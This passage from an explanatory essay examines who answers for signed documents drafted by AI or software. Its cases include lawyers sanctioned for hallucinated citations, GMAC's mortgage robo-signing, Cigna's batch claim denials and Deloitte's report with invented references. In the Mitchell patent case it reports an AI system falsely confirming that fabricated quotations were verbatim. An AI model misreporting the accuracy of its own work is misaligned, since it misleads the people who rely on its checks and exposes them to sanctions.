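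When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. The court did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She then named several legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries on three of them and found none of the bad quotations. Two of the others were generative AI products. Asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She never described any steps to verify the brief, so the court concluded that she had taken none.

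The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, took the same position in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), in which a panel sanctioned two lawyers in June for both false authorities and lack of candour. According to the law firm Steptoe, the panel wrote that there is "no upside" to denying the use of AI.

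A lawyer comparing the cases might doubt that. Seth confessed before the judge noticed anything, and was fined twice as much as Hersh. Joe and Kula, who had no part in the drafting, also paid more than Hersh. Different courts set these amounts, and nobody coordinates them.

### The certificate that the Fifth Circuit rejected

The Fifth Circuit had once considered a rule, drafted by three of its judges, that would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped to prepare it or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Many of the thirteen public comments the court received argued that existing rules already oblige lawyers to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. Elrod defends that choice in the *Fletcher* opinion but concedes that the problem has since got worse.

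A certificate would have some advantages over a general duty. Lawyers would sign it at filing, when they can still correct the brief. Before signing one, Cooper would have had to ask Seth whether he had used AI, and Seth, who in fact said nothing, would have had to tell the truth or lie. A false certificate would also be easier to punish than a careless brief, because the signer would have made a specific statement about a specific act. Disclosure would also show opponents and judges which filings to check first. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) discusses the work of Raymond Brescia, a law professor who favours such rules as a complement to sanctions because they operate before the harm is done.

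It is true that the duty already exists, but that objection is not decisive because people often need reminding of their duties. Other objections are stronger. Publishers have built generative AI into ordinary legal research services, so a lawyer may not know whether any of it contributed to a brief, and the first option on the form would often be untrue. A special certificate for AI text could also suggest that other text needs less checking, though a false quotation does the same damage whoever wrote it. The greatest weakness is that Joe and Kula had already put their names to an implied certificate without opening the document, and could have ticked a box just as easily.

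The wording of a certificate matters more than whether there is one. "A human has checked this for accuracy" does not identify the human, what they checked, or what they checked it against. A line naming the person who opened each cited decision would be harder to sign absent-mindedly, and would give a signer like Kula something specific to ask for. Several US courts have adopted rules or standing orders on AI. Comparing the rate of fabricated citations in those courts with the rate elsewhere would be more useful than further argument.

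### When a second AI does the checking

Brian Mitchell, a patent lawyer in San Francisco, checked his citations, in a sense, before filing them. He represented the firearm accessory maker Magpul in a patent suit against Mission First Tactical. He had to file a chart proposing meanings for disputed terms in the patents, with supporting quotations from the patents and the patent office's file on them.

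Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that Mitchell told the judge in April 2025 that he had uploaded the documents to an AI system and asked it for supporting passages. He then asked it to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and to double-check its work, and it reported no problems. He gave the results to a second AI system, which missed the errors and, in his words, "compounded the problem". He said both products were top of the line.

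Only two of the chart's 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and none of its 26 citations to the patent office's files were. Mission First Tactical's lawyer spotted problems with two of the terms. In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), Mitchell took full responsibility and admitted that he had not compared the citations with the source documents as thoroughly as he should have. He lost the lead role in the case, and Magpul had to hire new lawyers. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the patent office's disciplinary arm posted a final order with a public reprimand on 27 August 2026, sixteen months after the errors were discovered. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) points to the second system's failure.

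Mitchell had made more effort than any of the five lawyers in Kansas, which raises the question of why that effort should not count as an inquiry. Under guidance from the US patent office (USPTO), what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on context. It can include finding out how a document was prepared, considering whether that method may have introduced errors, and verifying every factual and legal statement. The guidance does not specify who or what must do the verifying.

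Mitchell's procedure relied on an AI system's assurance that quotations were verbatim, which was itself output from the system under suspicion. He also described giving the second system "the results", which leaves it unclear whether that system had the patents too. Without them, it could not verify the quotations and could only judge them by how plausible they sounded, and they sounded plausible.

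Machine checking could meet the standard if it compared the draft with its sources. An ordinary text search would have been enough for Mitchell, because it would have shown whether each quotation appeared in an uploaded patent. A current model with the source documents could show each quotation next to the page it came from, so that the signer could check it. A lawyer could also learn how far to trust such a tool by planting false quotations and seeing whether it finds them. Courts have not been lenient with lawyers who skip such checks. Rodriguez describes a California case, *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, in which a lawyer had relied on an AI tool from LexisNexis, a leading legal publisher. The judge held that using a reputable tool in good faith was no excuse.

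A very small human check would have saved Mitchell. Because 46 of the 48 citations were false, opening two at random would have exposed a fake more than 99.9% of the time. A small check would also have worked in Kansas, where every citation that ChatGPT supplied on the disputed point was faulty. Lawyers may wrongly conclude from sanctions cases that a quick look is enough. If only two of the 48 citations had been false, opening two at random would have found a fake about 8% of the time. As models improve, more drafts will have only a few false citations, and the signer or the machine will have to check every citation.

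### Clients' research and judges' orders

Lawyers sometimes sign research that came from the client. The High Court in London's *Ayinde* ruling of June 2025 covered one such case and one other. In the other, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the one involving client research, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else used the AI. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them. The judges also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, which resembles what Robinson later ordered Joe to do.

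A US appeals court dealt with a similar case more gently. Law360's *3rd Circ. Scolds Atty For Using Client's AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania lawyer, Daniel Pallen, had put AI-assisted research from his client, a physician's assistant, into briefs without checking it. The court reprimanded Pallen, and one of the three judges thought the punishment too light.

Judges also sign drafts written by others. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants, so neither judge faced a fine.

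The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California case in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner for shared custody of their dog. Her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed order she drafted for the judge, who adopted it. Torres appealed on the ground that the ruling relied on fake law. The appeals court agreed that it did, but rejected his appeal because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

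### Do sanctions deter?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known count of court decisions about hallucinated material. His database had 509 entries in November 2025. Steptoe, writing after the Ninth Circuit's order of June 2026, reported more than 1,600 entries worldwide, including more than 1,100 from US courts. Many of these involve people who represent themselves. The Fifth Circuit counted only 239 entries for US lawyers in February 2026.

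Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, takes this kind of growth as evidence that Rule 11 is failing to deter, and at least one federal judge has drawn the same conclusion. The count is only weak evidence for that. The database records cases in which a court noticed a problem and wrote about it, so it misses fakes that nobody caught and grows when judges become more alert. It also doesn't track how many filings AI helped to write. If courts found 200 bad briefs among 100,000 AI-assisted ones in one year and 600 among 500,000 in the next, the number of cases would triple, but the rate would fall from 2 per thousand to 1.2. These figures are invented, but lawyers' use of AI has certainly grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work.

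Hersh's history is more direct evidence, though it concerns only one lawyer. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly in another case. He did not fine her, and she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce its standards. About three months later, she filed the brief with the 16 fabricated quotations.

The heaviest penalties have grown. In the cases that Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ran from $250 to $7,500, while orders to pay the other side's legal fees reached $85,567.75. Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine* (2026) reports a combined $60,000 in penalties against a Chicago lawyer and his firm, and describes how misuse of AI cut short the career of a government lawyer with thirty years in practice. Other courts have been much milder. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reported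 that a Pennsylvania judge had ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with local colleagues. In August, Judge Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in a Delaware federal court, imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, but warned him against doing it again.

A lawyer in a hurry is unlikely to know any of these amounts. The chance of getting caught probably matters more, and it depends largely on opponents, who found the errors in both the Lexos and the Magpul filings. Some courts now press opponents to check for such errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the ABA Journal reports, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed them. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's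 ethics committee, considers it a slippery slope to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. His concern is reasonable for fines, but withholding a fee award is easier to defend, since a lawyer who answers an argument without reading the cases behind it has not done the job well.

Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to reward opponents who find fakes. A party that wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A lawyer who does so avoids sanctions, and the party that found the fakes cannot recover its costs. Rodriguez would remove this protection for hallucinated law and let courts order compensation more freely, which would have benefited Overstock. But a lawyer who discovers a fake in an old brief would then have less reason to admit it. An exception for lawyers who report an error before anyone else raises it would largely solve this.

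### Must a court find bad faith?

Rodriguez also wants to settle a disagreement among the appeals courts. The original 1938 version of Rule 11 required bad faith, and judges rarely used it for forty years. A 1983 amendment introduced the objective test and made sanctions mandatory. Lawyers complained that this discouraged novel arguments, and a 1993 amendment made sanctions optional again. The committee responsible wrote in its notes that judges would ordinarily start proceedings themselves only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

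Some courts have built a stricter test on that remark. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, requires a finding of bad faith when judges act on their own initiative and the lawyer has no opportunity to withdraw the document, as the Kansas court acknowledged in a footnote. Kansas is in the Tenth Circuit, where Robinson could apply the objective test. She accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive her. All five lawyers might therefore have avoided Rule 11 sanctions in New York, although judges there punish lawyers who keep defending fake cases after learning they are fake, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case of this kind, did in 2023.

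The stricter test is reasonably meant to keep lawyers from fearing a fine for a merely weak argument when the judge who starts the proceedings is both accuser and decision-maker. But a made-up quotation is not a weak argument, and protecting it does nothing to protect novel arguments. A bad-faith test also depends on what the signer knew, so a signer who checks less is easier to defend. Of the five lawyers in Kansas, Joe and Kula would have had the best defence, because they had never opened the brief.

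## Signing in bulk: mortgage affidavits and insurance denials

Joe and Kula signed two court filings they had not opened. In 2009 an employee of the US lender GMAC Mortgage did much the same with about 10,000 documents a month, and doctors at the health insurer Cigna later signed denials of payment even faster. Outside lawyers had drafted the mortgage documents, and a simple matching program picked out the insurance claims, so neither case involved generative AI. But in both, the drafts arrived faster than the signers could check them, and we can estimate how long each signature took from sworn testimony and company records.

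### What the affidavits swore to

In about half of US states, a lender needs a court order to foreclose, which means taking a home because the owner has stopped paying the mortgage. To get the order without a trial, the lender files an affidavit, a written document in which an employee states under oath who owns the loan, that the borrower has defaulted, and how much is due. The affidavit replaces a live witness, so the employee must know these facts personally or from the lender's records. Many homeowners had no lawyer and did not contest the case, so the affidavit was often the main evidence before the judge.

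Jeffrey Stephan led the GMAC team that handled these documents. In *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken for a Florida case, he estimated that his 13 staff brought him 10,000 documents a month, including deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. He signed them in bulk, five days a week, and agreed that he had no personal knowledge of what they said. He accepted them as accurate because his team had checked them, but the team checked only which company he was signing for and relied on outside lawyers for the rest. As Stephan understood it, GMAC had told the lawyers which company was foreclosing, so GMAC's own mistakes could come back to it in the documents it was asked to sign.

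Notarization and witness signatures added little protection. Notaries certified that Stephan had appeared before them, but he testified that they were not present when he signed and often notarized the documents the next day. The two witnesses on the Florida document were members of his own team.

In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Nicole Bradbury, questioned Stephan about an affidavit in her case. Stephan had sworn that the loan records were under his "custody and control". According to *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he had received three days' training as team leader, had no role in foreclosures apart from signing, and did not remember signing this affidavit. An opposing lawyer had asked Cox to agree to use the transcript only in Bradbury's case, and Cox had refused.

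GMAC's lawyers had heard most of this in Florida six months earlier. The company did not act until September 2010, when Stephan's admissions led it to halt evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes similar depositions that employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo gave that summer.

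The practice became known as robo-signing. *Robo Signers* (Liddell and Liddell, 2013) quotes a court that defined it as completing foreclosure documents without personal knowledge of their truth and "without verification of the documents' contents". The speed of signing is often the best evidence that nobody verified anything, though it is not part of that definition.

### A minute per document

A month has about 21 working days, or 168 hours. If Stephan had done nothing but sign, he would have had about one minute for each of the 10,000 documents. He had less than that, because he also ran a second team, carried documents to the notary and waited for them.

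To check an affidavit properly, Stephan would have had to open the loan record, compare its balance and missed payments with those in the affidavit, and confirm who owned the loan. Even at a quick ten minutes each, checking 10,000 documents a month would have taken about 1,670 hours, the full-time work of ten people. If only a third of the documents needed such a check, GMAC would still have needed more than three full-time signers instead of Stephan alone.

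Time per item can show that a signer failed to check a document, but even an hour spent on it doesn't prove that the signer compared it with anything. Calculating the time also requires knowing how many items each person signed. In *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*, a Chase employee testified that the company's managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month, but that total doesn't show how long any one manager had for each.

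### The settlement and the prosecutions

National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010) reprints an announcement in which GMAC stressed that it began foreclosures only after many months of missed payments, when other efforts had failed. This is reasonable, since most of these homeowners probably did owe the money, and an honest affidavit would have led to the same result. But courts require affidavits partly to protect homeowners whose lender has the wrong balance or does not own the loan. GMAC's signing process could not identify those cases or show the company how many there were.

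In Bradbury's case, the judge found that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company suing her, had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith. He ordered Fannie Mae to pay the legal costs that the affidavit had caused her.

In February 2012, GMAC's parent company and four large banks reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it went to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, or roughly $1,480 each. The settlement also required the companies to base affidavits on a review of reliable evidence and barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

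The settlement left prosecutors free to bring criminal charges, but they brought few. The best-known defendant was Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Its staff had signed other people's names, and the scheme produced more than a million fraudulent documents. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison in 2013. Nevada charged two supervisors at DocX's parent company, but a judge dismissed the case. Neither Stephan nor the executives above him appear to have faced charges. Forged signatures were easier to prosecute than genuine signatures on unread documents, although either would have misled a judge who relied on them equally.

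### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees said that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

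Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. One colleague denied more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000. These three doctors seem to have signed most of the denials. At 1.2 seconds each, Dopke's would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week.

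The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials, so the average could include careful work on only a small share of difficult claims. If they had spent all of that time on difficult claims, at three minutes each, they could have examined 2,000, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the total. Giving every claim three minutes would have taken about 46 doctors working full time for the two months.

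Dopke denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. He appealed. A second Cigna doctor, who presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer disagreed and found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

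Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing summarising both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that its directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

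Cigna could make the better argument that if coverage depends only on whether two codes match, a computer will apply the rule more reliably than a tired doctor, and a doctor who studied the codes for ten minutes would add nothing. That is a good reason to automate the comparison, but not to put a doctor's name on the result. A doctor can improve the decision by considering what the codes leave out, most of which is in the patient's file.

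### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, because they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients alleged that their policies promised a decision by a medical director. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of such a promise. He also reasoned that doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. He had to assume the patients' allegations were true when ruling on the motion to dismiss, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was right.

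Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost their other claims too. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence against it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients suing other insurers have also had trouble proving that an algorithm was involved. The records that would prove it are held by the insurer, and a patient may have only a letter signed by a doctor.

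A fourth patient dropped out in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Both still accuse Cigna of breaching its duties as the administrator of their health plans. Only Dababneh still has a claim under California's unfair competition law, because Rentsch sued too late.

Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives the latest public timetable. By late August Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath in depositions shared with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply to turn the case into a class action, and a deadline in March 2027 for the last brief on that question. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. More than three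 years after the patients sued, no court has established how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim.

### What California now requires

California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, but Cigna could argue that licensed doctors were signing its denials. The state's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) makes that defense harder to use. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

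California's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent licensed professional must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

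The Act sets no minimum time for a review, does not limit how many denials a doctor may sign in a day, and does not require a log of the records the doctor opened. An insurer might therefore show its doctors a one-line summary and call that the clinical history. But the Act does set a minimum for what the doctor must consider, and batch signing as Cigna's former employees described it would not meet that minimum. This rule is better than a minimum time, which a doctor could satisfy by waiting for a timer to run out. A log would make the rule much easier to enforce.

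State regulators can inspect the software and fine the insurer, but not the doctor, for each failure. An insurer that writes to a patient's doctor about a denial must give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. Dopke denied about 60,000 claims in one month. If one in twenty of those denials had led the patient's doctor to call, she would have had 3,000 calls to answer.

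The Act still lets software approve claims by itself. If California enforces the Act, denying a claim will take some of a doctor's time, while approving one will take almost no effort, so insurers may pay more of the small claims. Drozd expected mandatory clinician review to have that effect. The Act will not help everyone, because federal law exempts self-funded employer health plans from most state insurance rules.

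### Why signing was easier than stopping

Before PxDx, a nurse and a doctor typically looked at a claim before Cigna denied it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than reviewing it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If those figures are right, an ordinary review would have cost more than the denial saved, so Cigna could profit from these denials only because its doctors were not properly reviewing them.

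Wrong denials also cost Cigna little. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and a patient who won received what Cigna should have paid in the first place. If Cigna wrongly denied a hundred $350 claims and all five patients who appealed won, it would pay $1,750 plus the cost of handling five appeals, instead of $35,000.

Each month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Dopke finished 121,000 claims in two months. A director who spent five minutes on each claim would have finished about 3,900 in that time. Even if nobody threatened slow doctors, few people would want to explain that difference to a manager. The batch screen also encouraged speed, because a doctor could deny fifty claims with a click but had to open a file to question one.

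Another 10,000 documents arrived for Stephan every month, though he is not known to have had a scorecard or a formal quota. If he had questioned one, somebody would have had to go back to the outside lawyers and a foreclosure would have waited, whereas signing it had no consequences for him unless a homeowner's lawyer called him to testify.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of relying on automation had left them poorly prepared to fly the aircraft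 when the autopilot disconnected.

Bulk signing looks like a deliberate moral crumple zone, since the company needs a person's name, hires someone to supply it, and controls how much that person must sign. Some of the publicity fits Elish's argument. GMAC called the problem the "Actions of Robo-Signer" in the headline of its announcement, and the press named both Stephan and Dopke.

The legal consequences fell mostly on companies rather than on the people who signed. National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reports that Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, blamed the bank for failing to follow basic legal procedure. GMAC's parent and the banks paid for the settlement. Brown went to prison, but for running a scheme rather than for signing what someone else gave her. In California, the patients sued Cigna and not its medical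 directors.

Signing in such volume probably helped protect the signers. Nobody can plausibly blame a mistaken denial on one doctor's lapse of attention when the company's own documents show that the doctor had 1.2 seconds for it. A person who signs a single document has no such evidence, so Elish's worry applies more to someone like Michael Doell, the associate in Kansas whose superiors told him not to review the brief's substance.

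An obvious reply to Elish is that a professional can refuse to sign. This is convincing for Cigna's directors, who were licensed doctors and knew what a medical review involves. One of the three fastest had worked at Cigna for over 30 years. Stephan had no profession to support him if he refused, but he didn't need expertise to know whether he had looked at a loan's records before swearing to an affidavit about them. He and the doctors are responsible for what they signed, even though their employers set the pace.

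Refusing would have done less for the homeowners and patients. GMAC had trained Stephan in three days and could have trained a replacement as quickly. Doctors would have been harder for Cigna to replace, but at 1.2 seconds a claim, a colleague could have taken over all of Dopke's denials by working an extra 20 hours a month. One person's refusal would probably have changed little unless they also told a regulator, a court or a reporter how the signing worked. At GMAC, this came out because Cox and a homeowner's lawyer in Florida questioned Stephan under oath.

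## When an organisation signs: consulting reports, factory procedures and published text

GMAC and Cigna at least put a person's name on each document. Consulting firms often sign a report with only the firm's name, so readers may not know who checked it, or whether anyone did. In 2025 the Australian government received such a report from Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms.

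### Deloitte's review of a welfare penalty system

Australia can suspend or cancel the benefits of unemployed people who miss appointments or do not apply for enough jobs. The rules and software for this make up the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to find out whether the system was working as intended. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte examined the system against operational policy, business rules and IT. The review was sensitive because of robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

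Deloitte issued a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report on 4 July. Six footnotes in the report cited specific pages of a book about justice in the welfare state, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who never wrote it. The report also attributed a second nonexistent book to Crawford and a nonexistent article to Carolyn Adams, and it cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title.

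The most serious invention was a quotation from a judge. The Federal Court made orders with the agreement of both sides in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about robodebt. Deloitte's report attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis" and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 as their source. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither the sentences nor those paragraphs.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told reporters that the report was full of fabricated references, according to Fortune (2025). The department and Deloitte received questions from the *Australian Financial Review* on 22 August, seven weeks after the final report.

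The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had checked some footnotes before delivery. E-mails it later released show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links under the heading of formatting issues. The official had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check did not catch them.

### What the AI tools did, and who knew

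Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance. Just before issuing the documents, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on older OpenAI models, to shorten an existing summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format" draft citations using a source list and a style guide. The team regarded both tasks as publishing work. Asking a model to complete a citation can lead it to fill in missing details even when it doesn't have the correct ones.

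According to the letter, Deloitte had trained the team to review all AI output against source materials, and the team's review had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), signed by its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear from the two letters whether the team followed the procedure and still missed these errors, in which case Deloitte needs a better procedure, or skipped it, in which case Deloitte needs a way to detect skipped reviews.

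The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool on its own servers for analysing computer code. It did not know about the citations. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, disputed this in a letter of 9 September, which the department has released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

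Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The instalment was worth about US$64,000, a little over a fifth of the report's price, which Fortune gives as US$290,000.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October. In the accompanying letter, Deloitte listed its changes, including a new disclosure about AI. According to the letter, the disclosure covers the code analysis that the department had approved but not the citation work that caused the errors, so a reader who relied on it would suspect the wrong part of the report.

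### Can the recommendations stand without the citations?

Deloitte stood by its findings from the first day, before it knew what was wrong with the report. It wrote in a draft press statement that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening, about seven hours after the department had asked for an explanation, Deloitte stated in writing that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the newspaper asked about the *Amato* quotation, which was in the body of the report.

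Rudge took the opposite view in TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*, arguing that nobody can trust the recommendations when the report's foundation is flawed.

Rudge's argument is too sweeping, because the report's findings rested on different kinds of evidence. Deloitte's team also studied the software, collected internal documents and interviewed people. If it found code that imposes a penalty the law does not allow, that finding is correct even if the footnotes on legal scholarship are wrong. The legal conclusions are more vulnerable to false citations. According to the invented quotation, a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. That may well be good law, but a reader now needs another authority for it.

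Deloitte's replacement references weaken its defence. It replaced Adams's nonexistent article on social security with her real article on the office of Australia's information commissioner, introduced with "Cf" (compare), and added a work by two other writers. In all six footnotes that cited Crawford's imaginary book, it substituted one chapter she had co-written. It seems more likely that somebody looked for sources to support sentences already in the report than that the model had garbled sources the team had used. The two Adams titles have almost nothing in common, and restoring a garbled source should not require an extra one.

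The Carney article is real, but citing it raises a similar problem. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation to manage the software's development under one overall strategy, with a modular design. The newspaper's source objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and said modular software would make room for human review and individual treatment. Deloitte may be right about the software, but the argument is its own, and the citation adds no support.

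If Deloitte can remove a source without affecting a finding, the source was not supporting the finding, and the footnote made the evidence look stronger than it was. A recommendation can still be valid without its citations, but somebody has to trace it back to an interview, a document or a piece of code. Ideally that person would come from outside the firm. Deloitte called its recheck an "Independent Review", but its own chief risk officer directed it.

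Even the citations took several attempts to fix. The department's staff checked about 140 entries for the final report, marked about a third for review, and could not find around 20 of the works. Many of their other queries concerned minor errors, such as a wrong year. Five entries gave the same wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The staff caught the mistake in three of them but marked the other two as accurate, even though the right number was in the same spreadsheet. In February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version.

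### The firm's liability and the person's

Deloitte had similar trouble in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a plan for staffing Newfoundland and Labrador's health system, for which the provincial government paid C$1.6 million. At least four of the plan's citations did not exist. Deloitte acknowledged the errors but stood by its work. The health department said the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the citations did not affect. That is a better defence than the one in Australia, because the province can compare a forecast with what later happens.

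A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the regulator of the province's accountants. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reports that the regulator decided in May 2026 that it could not investigate. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator. Neither the registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, nor any of the regulator's members took part in the work. According to Bruce, the report used only the brand name "Deloitte" until the small print on the last page. He argues that the consultants benefit from the accountants' reputation without meeting the accountants' standards. An engineer's seal prevents this confusion by showing whose licence is at stake.

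A firm decides how much time its staff have for checking, and it can refund a fee, pay damages and rewrite its procedures. A named professional can lose a licence and can say under questioning which sources they opened. When only the firm signs, the client may get some money back without learning who checked what. In the letters that the Australian departments released, the names of the partners who signed are blacked out, and Gorton wrote only that "appropriate actions" were under way. Rishniw also seems to have wanted an individual to answer for the work. After the *Amato* quotation came to light, the department wrote to someone at Deloitte demanding "your personal assurance" that the corrected report would be verified.

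Naming authors does not ensure that anyone checks the work, though. EY's Canadian firm credited three employees, two of them partners, with a 2025 report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that 16 of the 27 citations were hallucinations, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. EY withdrew the report, according to a headline in ACS.

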